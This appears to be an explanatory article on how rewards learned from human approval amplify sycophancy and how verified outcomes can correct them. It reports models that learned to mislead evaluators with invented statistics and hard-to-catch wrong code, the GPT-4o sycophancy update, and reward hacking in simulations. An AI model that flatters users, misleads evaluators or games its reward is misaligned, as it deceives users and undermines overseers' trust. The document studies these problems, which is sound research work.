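# Correcting a reward learned from human approval with verified outcomes, and when the correction fails

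## What are an approval reward and a verified outcome?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers collect the judgements, fit a second model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the method is appealing because most people can tell a better answer from a worse one, even in the many tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

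People also approve of wrong answers, and a model trained on their approval can learn to give more wrong answers. One remedy is to check some answers against the truth and use the results to correct the reward, so that approval counts for less on the kinds of answer where it has proved unreliable. Checks usually cost more than approval and their results often arrive later, so developers tend to have far fewer checks than approvals.

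### An assistant, a rater and a check

Some users just ask an assistant a factual question, while others first state a belief about the answer, which is sometimes false. For example, a user might write that the hottest planet is surely Mercury and ask the assistant to confirm. The assistant can say that the hottest planet is Venus, or it can agree with the user. Agreeing with a false belief that a user has stated is called sycophancy.

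A rater reads the exchange and approves (a = 1) or disapproves (a = 0) of the answer without knowing whether it is correct. Many chat products collect such judgements with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Later, somebody looks up the surface temperatures of the planets and records the verified outcome, or verified label, as y = 1 if the answer was correct and y = 0 if it was not. In other settings, y may stand for whether an answer was useful, such as whether a suggested repair got the machine running.

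The two marks disagree when a rater approves a wrong answer (a = 1, y = 0) or doesn't approve a right one (a = 0, y = 1). A developer may have approval marks for nearly every answer but verified outcomes for only a small share.

Two more symbols complete the notation. The prompt x is the question together with whatever the user said beforehand, and z is the assistant's answer. (Most papers write y for the answer, which would clash with the outcome.)

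### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, z), which later training tries to raise. In the usual procedure a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers fit the reward model to many such choices. The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and describes paired comparisons of any kind:

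P(z₁ preferred to z₂) = σ(r(x, z₁) − r(x, z₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

To build the model, developers typically take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, r, instead of the next word. For each recorded comparison, they compute the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and they adjust the model to reduce the total. The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes affect the adjustment most.

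Only differences in reward matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no predicted choice, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be false. A rater who compares "Mercury" with "Mars" will still pick one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

Single verdicts, such as a thumbs up or down, fit the same scale. Suppose a rater approves of an answer with probability σ(r), so the odds of approval are e^r. If the rater judges two answers independently and approves of exactly one, the probability that it is the first is e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), which is again σ(r₁ − r₂). Under these assumptions, rewards learned from single verdicts and from comparisons both measure how likely people are to approve.

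### Training against the reward

The base model, written π_0, is the language model before training against the reward; π_0(z | x) is the probability that it gives answer z to prompt x. If developers simply pushed the model towards the highest reward, it could end up producing whatever odd text happened to score well. Lambert's examples of such runs include repeated phrases, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use, training looks for the model π that maximises

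average r(x, z) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_0)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(z | x) / π_0(z | x)) over answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour differs more. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets the new model differ more from the original.

This problem has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and shift a little probability onto an answer z. The reward term rises at the rate r(x, z), while the penalty rises at the rate (1/β) × (log(π / π_0) + 1). At the optimum the net gain must be equal for all answers, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would still improve the total. It follows that log(π / π_0) equals βr plus a constant, and hence

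π_β(z | x) ∝ π_0(z | x) × e^(βr(x, z))

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": one divides by the sum over all answers so that the probabilities add to one. The trained model is thus the base model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. An answer to which the base model gives no probability at all stays at zero whatever its score.

Suppose the user believes the answer is Mercury, and the base model answers "Venus" 60% of the time and "Mercury" 40%, odds of 1.5 to 1. If three in four raters prefer "Venus", the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log 3, about 1.1, and training multiplies the odds by 3^β. The assistant then says "Venus" 82% of the time at β = 1, 93% at β = 2, and more than 99% at β = 4. If three in four raters preferred "Mercury" instead, training would lower the share of "Venus" answers to 33% at β = 1 and 14% at β = 2.

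Small preferences grow the same way. A split of 55 to 45 between two answers multiplies their odds by 1.2 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 10. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that seemingly minor errors in the reward can become large once a model trains hard against it.

The formula describes an ideal that real training algorithms only approximate. The approximation is best when training runs close to convergence on a model flexible enough to represent the solution. Developers can also apply pressure without further training by drawing N answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-N, and a larger N acts much like a larger β. Many papers use a different convention and multiply the penalty by β, so that a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model.

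### The truth, the judgement and the prediction

In the planet example, the true objective is a correct answer, and y records whether the assistant gave one. The rater's approval, a, is a human judgement of the answer, and the reward, r, is a learned prediction of that judgement. Training optimizes only r, so r is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective.

The reward model's prediction can differ from the raters' judgement because the developers collected too few comparisons, or because the model is scoring answers unlike any that the raters saw. Collecting more comparisons, across a wider range of answers, will reduce this error, but it won't correct the raters' own mistakes. If most raters wrongly think that Mercury is the hottest planet, more comparisons will only make the reward model predict that mistaken judgement more accurately.

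*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point with two doctors. A patient reports headaches on waking. A student doctor attributes them to stress and prescribes painkillers, but an experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a test. The available training data includes plenty of advice from students but little from the expert. With unlimited student data and a perfect fit, a model would learn the student's policy, and only data from the expert could improve it further.

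Verified labels address this gap because they let the developer compare the score with the truth directly. A high r with y = 0 shows that the reward is misleading for that answer, whatever the cause. The rater's verdict, if available, helps identify the cause. If the rater approved the wrong answer (a = 1), that suggests the error came from the rater. If the rater disapproved (a = 0), the reward model predicted that verdict badly.

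Some questions have no y to record. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better. Only the first question has a right answer. For the second, we can learn only from people's preferences, and an expert's opinion would be another preference.

Many user questions about politics, manners or taste are like the poems, in that raters may disagree because their values differ rather than because some of them are mistaken. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score. Halpern and colleagues recount that, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible model, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, which comes from an old voting rule and is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favours broadly acceptable answers over ones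 that divide opinion. Verified labels can't settle whether it should, because that depends on how to weigh people's values.

Even for a factual question, correctness is rarely all that matters in an answer. Two answers may both name Venus, but one may explain the planet's thick atmosphere clearly and the other confusingly. Both get y = 1, so a developer who trained on y alone would lose what the raters knew about the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that automatic checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality and that human feedback remains necessary for subjective tasks.

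### Where verified labels come from

The cheapest verified labels come from programs. If the request is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, for example, a unit test runs the function on inputs with known correct outputs and gives y = 1 if all the outputs match. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes such checks as instant and nearly free. Setting them up is expensive. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that one training task with its grader typically costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering. The same grader can then score any number of attempts.

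Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats passing the public tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, because a program that fails is almost certainly wrong, while one that passes may still break on an untested input. When such checks are good and cover every task of interest, developers can train on them directly and leave approval out. Correcting an approval reward is useful in the other cases, where only some answers are ever checked.

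Proof checkers give the strongest labels. A checker for a formal language such as Lean goes through a mathematical proof step by step and accepts it only if each step follows. The delay is negligible for short proofs and modest even for extremely long ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), experts had carefully vetted the statement, and the communities certified the result within about a day. The main limitation is that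 a person or model must first write the answer in the formal language, which rules out most of what people ask an assistant.

Expert review can cover a much wider range of work, but it costs much more. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations assessed work that AI models had produced, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at median wages, which is probably an underestimate for people with their experience. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. The price of an expert label depends heavily on the question, because looking up a fact such as the temperature of Venus is quicker than auditing a spreadsheet.

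An expert's judgment can be approval or a verified label, depending on the question. The reviewers in *GDPval* ranked pieces of work against each other, took style and format into account, and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Such a ranking is approval from a better-informed person. An expert's judgment is a verified label when it settles a question with a right answer, such as whether the totals in a spreadsheet are correct.

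Developers often use another AI model as the reviewer and have it mark each answer against a written list of criteria. According to Lambert, each judgement costs less than a cent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable" and cautions that agreement with a stronger judge does not establish correctness. A judge that imitates human raters can share their misconceptions, in which case its verdicts count as approval rather than verified outcomes.

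The last source is what happens later. A forecast comes true or fails, a patient recovers or returns, or a program crashes a month after release. Recording such an outcome may take almost no extra work if somebody already keeps the records, and it can show that an answer was useful in ways no test was designed to measure. The delay depends on the event, from a day for tomorrow's weather to five years for a five-year prognosis. If nobody acts on an answer, the outcome that would have tested it may never occur.

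## How does training on approval pull a model away from correct answers?

Training a model on an approval reward usually raises the reward. It makes answers more correct only if the reward still predicts what raters would say about the new answers and the raters still tend to prefer correct answers. Both conditions can fail as the model is optimized more strongly for the reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the first kind of failure by simulation. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in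 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since fitted a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. The gold score is right by definition in these simulations, so studying what happens when the judges themselves make mistakes requires people and questions with known answers.

### A test with human evaluators

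*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

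For the task based on passages, the researchers trained against two reward models in separate runs. One learned from people's judgements of arguments on the same task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the simple checks that people had written in a pilot study.

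Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The sample had 250 questions per task. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. In all three runs, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged right |
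|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the first run, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

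The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model's mistakes were harder to find. Its wrong arguments consistently supported one side and cited invented statistics, whereas the earlier model had often contradicted itself. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout revealed the error.

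Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which depended on choosing the right option or passing the full set of tests, and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a developer who tracked only approval would have thought this the least successful run. Evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers grew much less. For the passages, the reward depended only on the model's choice and not on how well it argued, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

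Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect by making the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they call their own empirical evidence "not comprehensive". In another forum post, they say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary training. The case that the effect exists rests more on the mathematics and the studies below.

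### Which answers gain from training

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training makes a behaviour more common. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g(z) be 1 if answer z agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Since training reweights the base model's answers by e^(βr), the trained model's rate of agreement is the base model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z, the base model's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the original rate of agreement leaves

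change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than the rest. Because g is only ever 0 or 1, the formula simplifies further. If p is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

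In the planet example, when three in four raters prefer "Mercury", the weights at β = 1 are 3 for "Mercury" and 1 for "Venus". With p = 0.4, Z is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the probability of "Mercury" rises by 0.24 × 2 / 1.8, or 27 percentage points.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model nearly always gives the same answer. Shapira and colleagues infer that training on approval has almost no effect on a model that is confident of a fact whatever the user believes. This holds when β is small, but not when it is large. A model that says "Mercury" 1% of the time would say it 3% of the time at β = 1. At β = 4, the weight of "Mercury" is 81 times that of "Venus", and the model would say "Mercury" 45% of the time.

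When β is small, e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers). Its direction then depends only on whether agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement.

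### How raters create the gap

A reward model learns the gap in reward between an agreeing answer and a correcting one from raters' comparisons of the two. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and comparisons are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap. If the choices fit the formula badly, the model's error can hide a small bias or even reverse its sign.

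Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds of agreement winning are negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak training would make the model agree a little less.

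Raters may favour a false answer because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic rewards than ratings from independent people, though they didn't test this.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the bias in existing data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the results to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made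 an answer more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers 266 common misconceptions. For each one, workers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher for 95% of the whole set. Sharma and colleagues chose each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures describe unusually persuasive sycophancy, the kind that strong optimisation would tend to find.

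### How often the gap occurs

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three models.

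The sign of the gap also predicted behaviour. As N grew, best-of-N sampling from a separate model gave more sycophantic answers on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and fewer on the others. This is partly expected, since best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer. The test was still informative because the gap was measured on answers written to instruction, and it might not have carried over to answers a model gives without such instructions.

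The same design leaves some doubt about the 30% to 40% figure. One set of responses came from an instruction to support the user's stance and the other from an instruction to put accuracy first, so the two sets may also differ in tone. A reward model that scores encouraging prose higher would show a gap even if it did not reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment.

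### Why the direction can change with pressure

The mean gap determines the direction only when β is small. At larger β, the weights e^(βr) become so unequal that a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with rare, high-scoring corrections, but the reverse is equally possible.

Suppose that every correcting answer receives a reward of 1. Among agreeing answers, 99% receive 0, and the 1% that are very persuasive receive 3. The mean reward for agreeing answers is only 0.03, so weak training reduces agreement. If the base model agrees 40% of the time, the rate falls to 23% at β = 1, then rises to 31% at β = 2 and 73% at β = 3. Nearly all the agreement at β = 3 comes from the persuasive answers, whose share of the model's output rises from 0.4% before training to 72%. A developer who tested the reward only at β = 1 would conclude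 that it reduces sycophancy and miss the increase under stronger training.

A sample of 100 answers from this base model would usually contain none of the persuasive ones. The average reward of each group is easy to estimate from such a sample, but the effect of strong pressure depends on answers that the sample probably missed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The company began to withdraw the update within days because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

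OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people give before they know the results of following the advice. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

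When a reward combines several signals, a modest change in their weights can reverse what training encourages. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting the user 1 point higher than agreeing, while user ratings score agreeing 2 points higher than correcting. The combined reward favours correcting if ratings have less than a third of the total weight, and agreeing if they have more.

User approval also helped the update pass review. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. The company now says this was the wrong decision.

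This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI doesn't report a training run that left out only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Based on this account, user ratings likely contributed to the change, but we can't tell how much of it they caused.

### What a reward model's accuracy score misses

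Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, using comparisons held back from training. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that this accuracy can look acceptable even when many of the training labels are bad.

Wu first tested for choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for another. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of the swaps, and many praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. This suggests that people hold many of these preferences loosely. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because a normal labelling platform records the first click.

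In a later experiment, Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of the pairs, then tested them on unaltered pairs. The smaller of two models lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30% swapped. Its average reward margin, which is how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one, shrank much faster and had halved when 16% of labels were swapped. The larger model's margin halved at about 33%.

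Randomly swapping preference labels weakens a majority without overturning it. If 90% of raters prefer an answer, its lead is 2.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. After 30% of the labels are swapped, 66% of the recorded choices still favour it, and its lead is about 0.7. The accuracy score does not drop because the better answer is still ahead. Errors concentrated on close calls do more harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 20% when the swaps were random.

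Wu then used the corrupted models for best-of-N selection and scored the selected outputs with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, selection was no better than picking at random, but the corrupted model's scores kept rising as N increased.

Shared mistakes are even harder to detect, because the held-out comparisons contain them too. If three in four raters choose "Mercury", a reward model that prefers "Mercury" scores 75% on that question and one that prefers "Venus" scores 25%. This accuracy measures agreement with raters, so a developer who uses it to choose between reward models will favor those that share the raters' bias.

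### Could sycophancy have other causes?

Rewarding agreement may explain less of a model's sycophancy than all this suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contributed. Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, but from a different starting model, made it less common to repeat the mistake about the poem. The covariance result allows for this, since it depends on the base model's answers as well as on the reward.

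*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It graded answers in three human preference datasets to test whether people preferred the more agreeable one. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

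These results count against the idea that people simply like flattery and suggest that the choice of raters and instructions matters a great deal, but they don't show that the data is harmless. Without ties, the split of 35.5 to 24.9 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1. If agreeableness were all that separated two answers, training at β = 5 would multiply their odds by about 6. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that raters who reward agreement with correct users may teach a model to agree with users in general. The size of either effect is unknown because the researchers audited the labels but did not train models on them.

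In one of their other experiments, an AI judge replaced human raters and scored answers for qualities such as supportiveness. Some of the judge's written criteria turned out to reward validating the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite qualities. The team chose the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to have this effect. The difference grew steadily during training, as the amplification account predicts, but here the bias came from the judge's instructions.

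A profile of the user in the prompt can also cause inappropriate agreement, without any new training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile before the question, such agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The experiment can't rule out that earlier training on approval taught the models to use profiles this way.

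The reward affects whether sycophancy persists, even when something else caused it. Sharma and colleagues reason that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it. In one test, they instructed the model to be sycophantic, so the reward was not the cause. They then drew 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model gave the highest score to a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal reward that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones cut this to about 25%, and in those remaining cases the model had produced no truthful answer to choose.

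## How does a model fitted to verified labels learn to trust approval less?

Developers would need to know whether every answer is true to build a reward that always ranks truthful answers first, and they usually know this for only a few. They can use those few to estimate how well approval predicts correctness, then apply the estimate to unchecked answers. The estimate has to vary with the situation, because raters who judge plain factual answers well may still approve of a false answer that agrees with the user.

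### Fitting the weight on approval

Suppose a developer has a set of answers that each come with a rater's verdict, a, and a verified outcome, y. For each answer the developer also records e, which is 1 if the answer echoes a belief the user stated and 0 if the user stated no belief. (An answer that contradicts the user is a different situation and would need a feature of its own.) The checks might give these figures, invented for illustration:

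| Situation | Correct if approved | Correct if disapproved | Weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief stated (e = 0) | 90% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Answer echoes the user's belief (e = 1) | 45% | 40% | 0.2 |

The weight is how much approval changes the log-odds that an answer is correct. When the user states no belief, the log-odds are 2.20 for approved answers (odds of 9 to 1) and −0.85 for disapproved ones (3 to 7), so the weight is about 3.0. When the answer echoes the user, the log-odds are −0.20 and −0.41, so the weight is about 0.2 and approval carries almost no information about correctness.

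A logistic regression can hold both weights in one formula:

log-odds that y = 1 = b₀ + b₁a + b₂e + b₃(a × e)

The weight on approval is b₁ + b₃e, which equals b₁ when the user states no belief and b₁ + b₃ when the answer echoes the user's belief. With the figures above, b₀ = −0.85, b₁ = 3.04, b₂ = 0.44 and b₃ = −2.84. The coefficient on the product term, b₃, lowers the weight from 3.0 to 0.2.

A model that can't represent the difference between the two groups gives approval the wrong weight in both. If the groups are the same size and raters approve half the answers in each, 67.5% of all approved answers and 35% of all disapproved answers are correct. The model then learns a single weight of about 1.35, which is less than half the correct weight for one group and more than six times the correct weight for the other.

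Adding e without the product barely helps. The best fit gives approval the same weight, 1.40, in both groups. It predicts that 76% of approved answers are correct when the user states no belief (the true figure is 90%) and 59% when the answer echoes the user (the true figure is 45%). This model can learn that echoing answers are wrong more often, but not that approval is less reliable for them.

The fitting procedure finds b₃ from the errors that remain. Each label changes a coefficient in proportion to the prediction minus the outcome, times the input that the coefficient multiplies. b₃ multiplies a × e, which is zero except for approved answers that echo the user. Among 100 of those answers, the model without the product predicts that 59 are correct, but only 45 are verified as correct. The excess of 14 moves b₃ below zero, and the other coefficients adjust until the predictions match the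 observed rates in all four cells of the table. The developer needs enough labels for approved answers that echo the user, but doesn't need to know why raters approve of them.

Real applications would have more features, such as the topic, the length of the answer or how confident it sounds. A neural network or a set of decision trees can find useful products of these features without the developer listing each one.

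### Using the fit on unchecked answers

During training the model writes new answers that no rater has seen. The developer therefore has to replace the verdict a with the reward model's predicted probability of approval, s = σ(r). If s adds nothing about correctness beyond what a and e already reveal, the estimated chance that an answer is correct becomes

0.30 + 0.60s when the user states no belief, and 0.40 + 0.05s when the answer echoes one.

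Raising predicted approval from 50% to 90% raises the estimate by 24 percentage points where raters are reliable, but by only 2 for an echoing answer. A model trained on this estimate therefore still gains from approval in the first case, but gains little from making an echoing answer more likeable.

The size of the weight matters more as optimisation pressure grows. If the developer uses the fitted log-odds as the reward and trains at β = 5, the single weight of 1.35 multiplies the odds of an approved echoing answer over a disapproved one by about 850, compared with 2.8 for the correct weight of 0.2. If approved echoing answers had been correct less often in the checks than disapproved ones, the weight would be negative and approval would lower an answer's reward.

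The developer needs verified labels only for the fit. After that, the developer can score any number of unchecked answers, as long as software can compute e for each one and the fitted rates still hold for the answers the trained model gives.

### Forms a correction can take

Researchers have changed rewards in several other ways, and few of them fit a weight to verified labels directly. The methods below differ mainly in where their information about the truth comes from. (Developers can also use labelled examples to rewrite the criteria that an AI judge applies.)

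| Correction | New score | Source of truth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added error term | r + g, where g depends on the situation | Comparisons of behaviour | Simulated preferences |
| Agreement penalty | r − λ if the answer agrees with a false belief | Knowing which beliefs are false | A derivation, plus tests of a similar penalty |
| Trust weight per rater | One reward, fitted with a weight for each rater | The majority of raters | Simulated raters |
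| Correctness gate | Correctness, plus other rewards if correct | A check of every answer | Real answer keys |
| Correctness-first ranking | Rank by y, then by preference score | A check of every answer | Real answer keys and expert assessments |

### Adding an error term

The fitted formula can be read as a correction that a developer could add to an existing score. When an answer echoes the user, the correction is −2.40 log-odds if the answer was approved and +0.44 if it was disapproved.

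*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method that learns such a term with a neural network, g. The method starts from a hand-written reward. In one example, a reward for high average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join. The method trains a controller on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference controller, refits g to all the comparisons so far, and repeats.

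Two penalties limit what g may change. The first pulls g towards zero on both runs in a pair when the original reward already ranks the better run higher. When the original reward ranks the worse run higher, g could fix the order by raising the better run's score or lowering the worse run's. The second penalty discourages changes to the better run's score, so g mostly lowers the worse run's. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers consider the usual fault. They weaken both penalties over time in case that assumption is wrong.

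The experiments tested the method in four simulations: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes on a small grid. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning g without the penalties. With nine runs per method, the method significantly outperformed every alternative at some stage in all the simulations except traffic. No alternative significantly outperformed it after the first round of comparisons.

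The method did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when it started from a random reward, so the original reward must contain some useful information. Performance there also fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the comparisons, which would lower raters' accuracy on a pair from, for example, 90% to 75%. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the controller worse.

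All these comparisons came from a simulated rater who knows the true reward but makes some random errors, so they served as verified outcomes. Ordinary approval could not replace them in the planet example. If most raters prefer "Mercury", a reward learned from approval already ranks it higher, and the penalty for changing a correct ranking would keep g at zero where the reward needs correcting.

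The correction g also doesn't stay at zero where nobody has made a comparison, because a neural network returns some value for every situation and the two penalties apply only to the runs in the comparison data. Outside that data, the correction is an extrapolation and may or may not help.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues subtract an amount λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They choose λ so that training leaves the model agreeing no more often than the base model did. Among all models that meet this condition, theirs stays closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce. With m₁ and m₀ again standing for the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the penalty is

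λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative.

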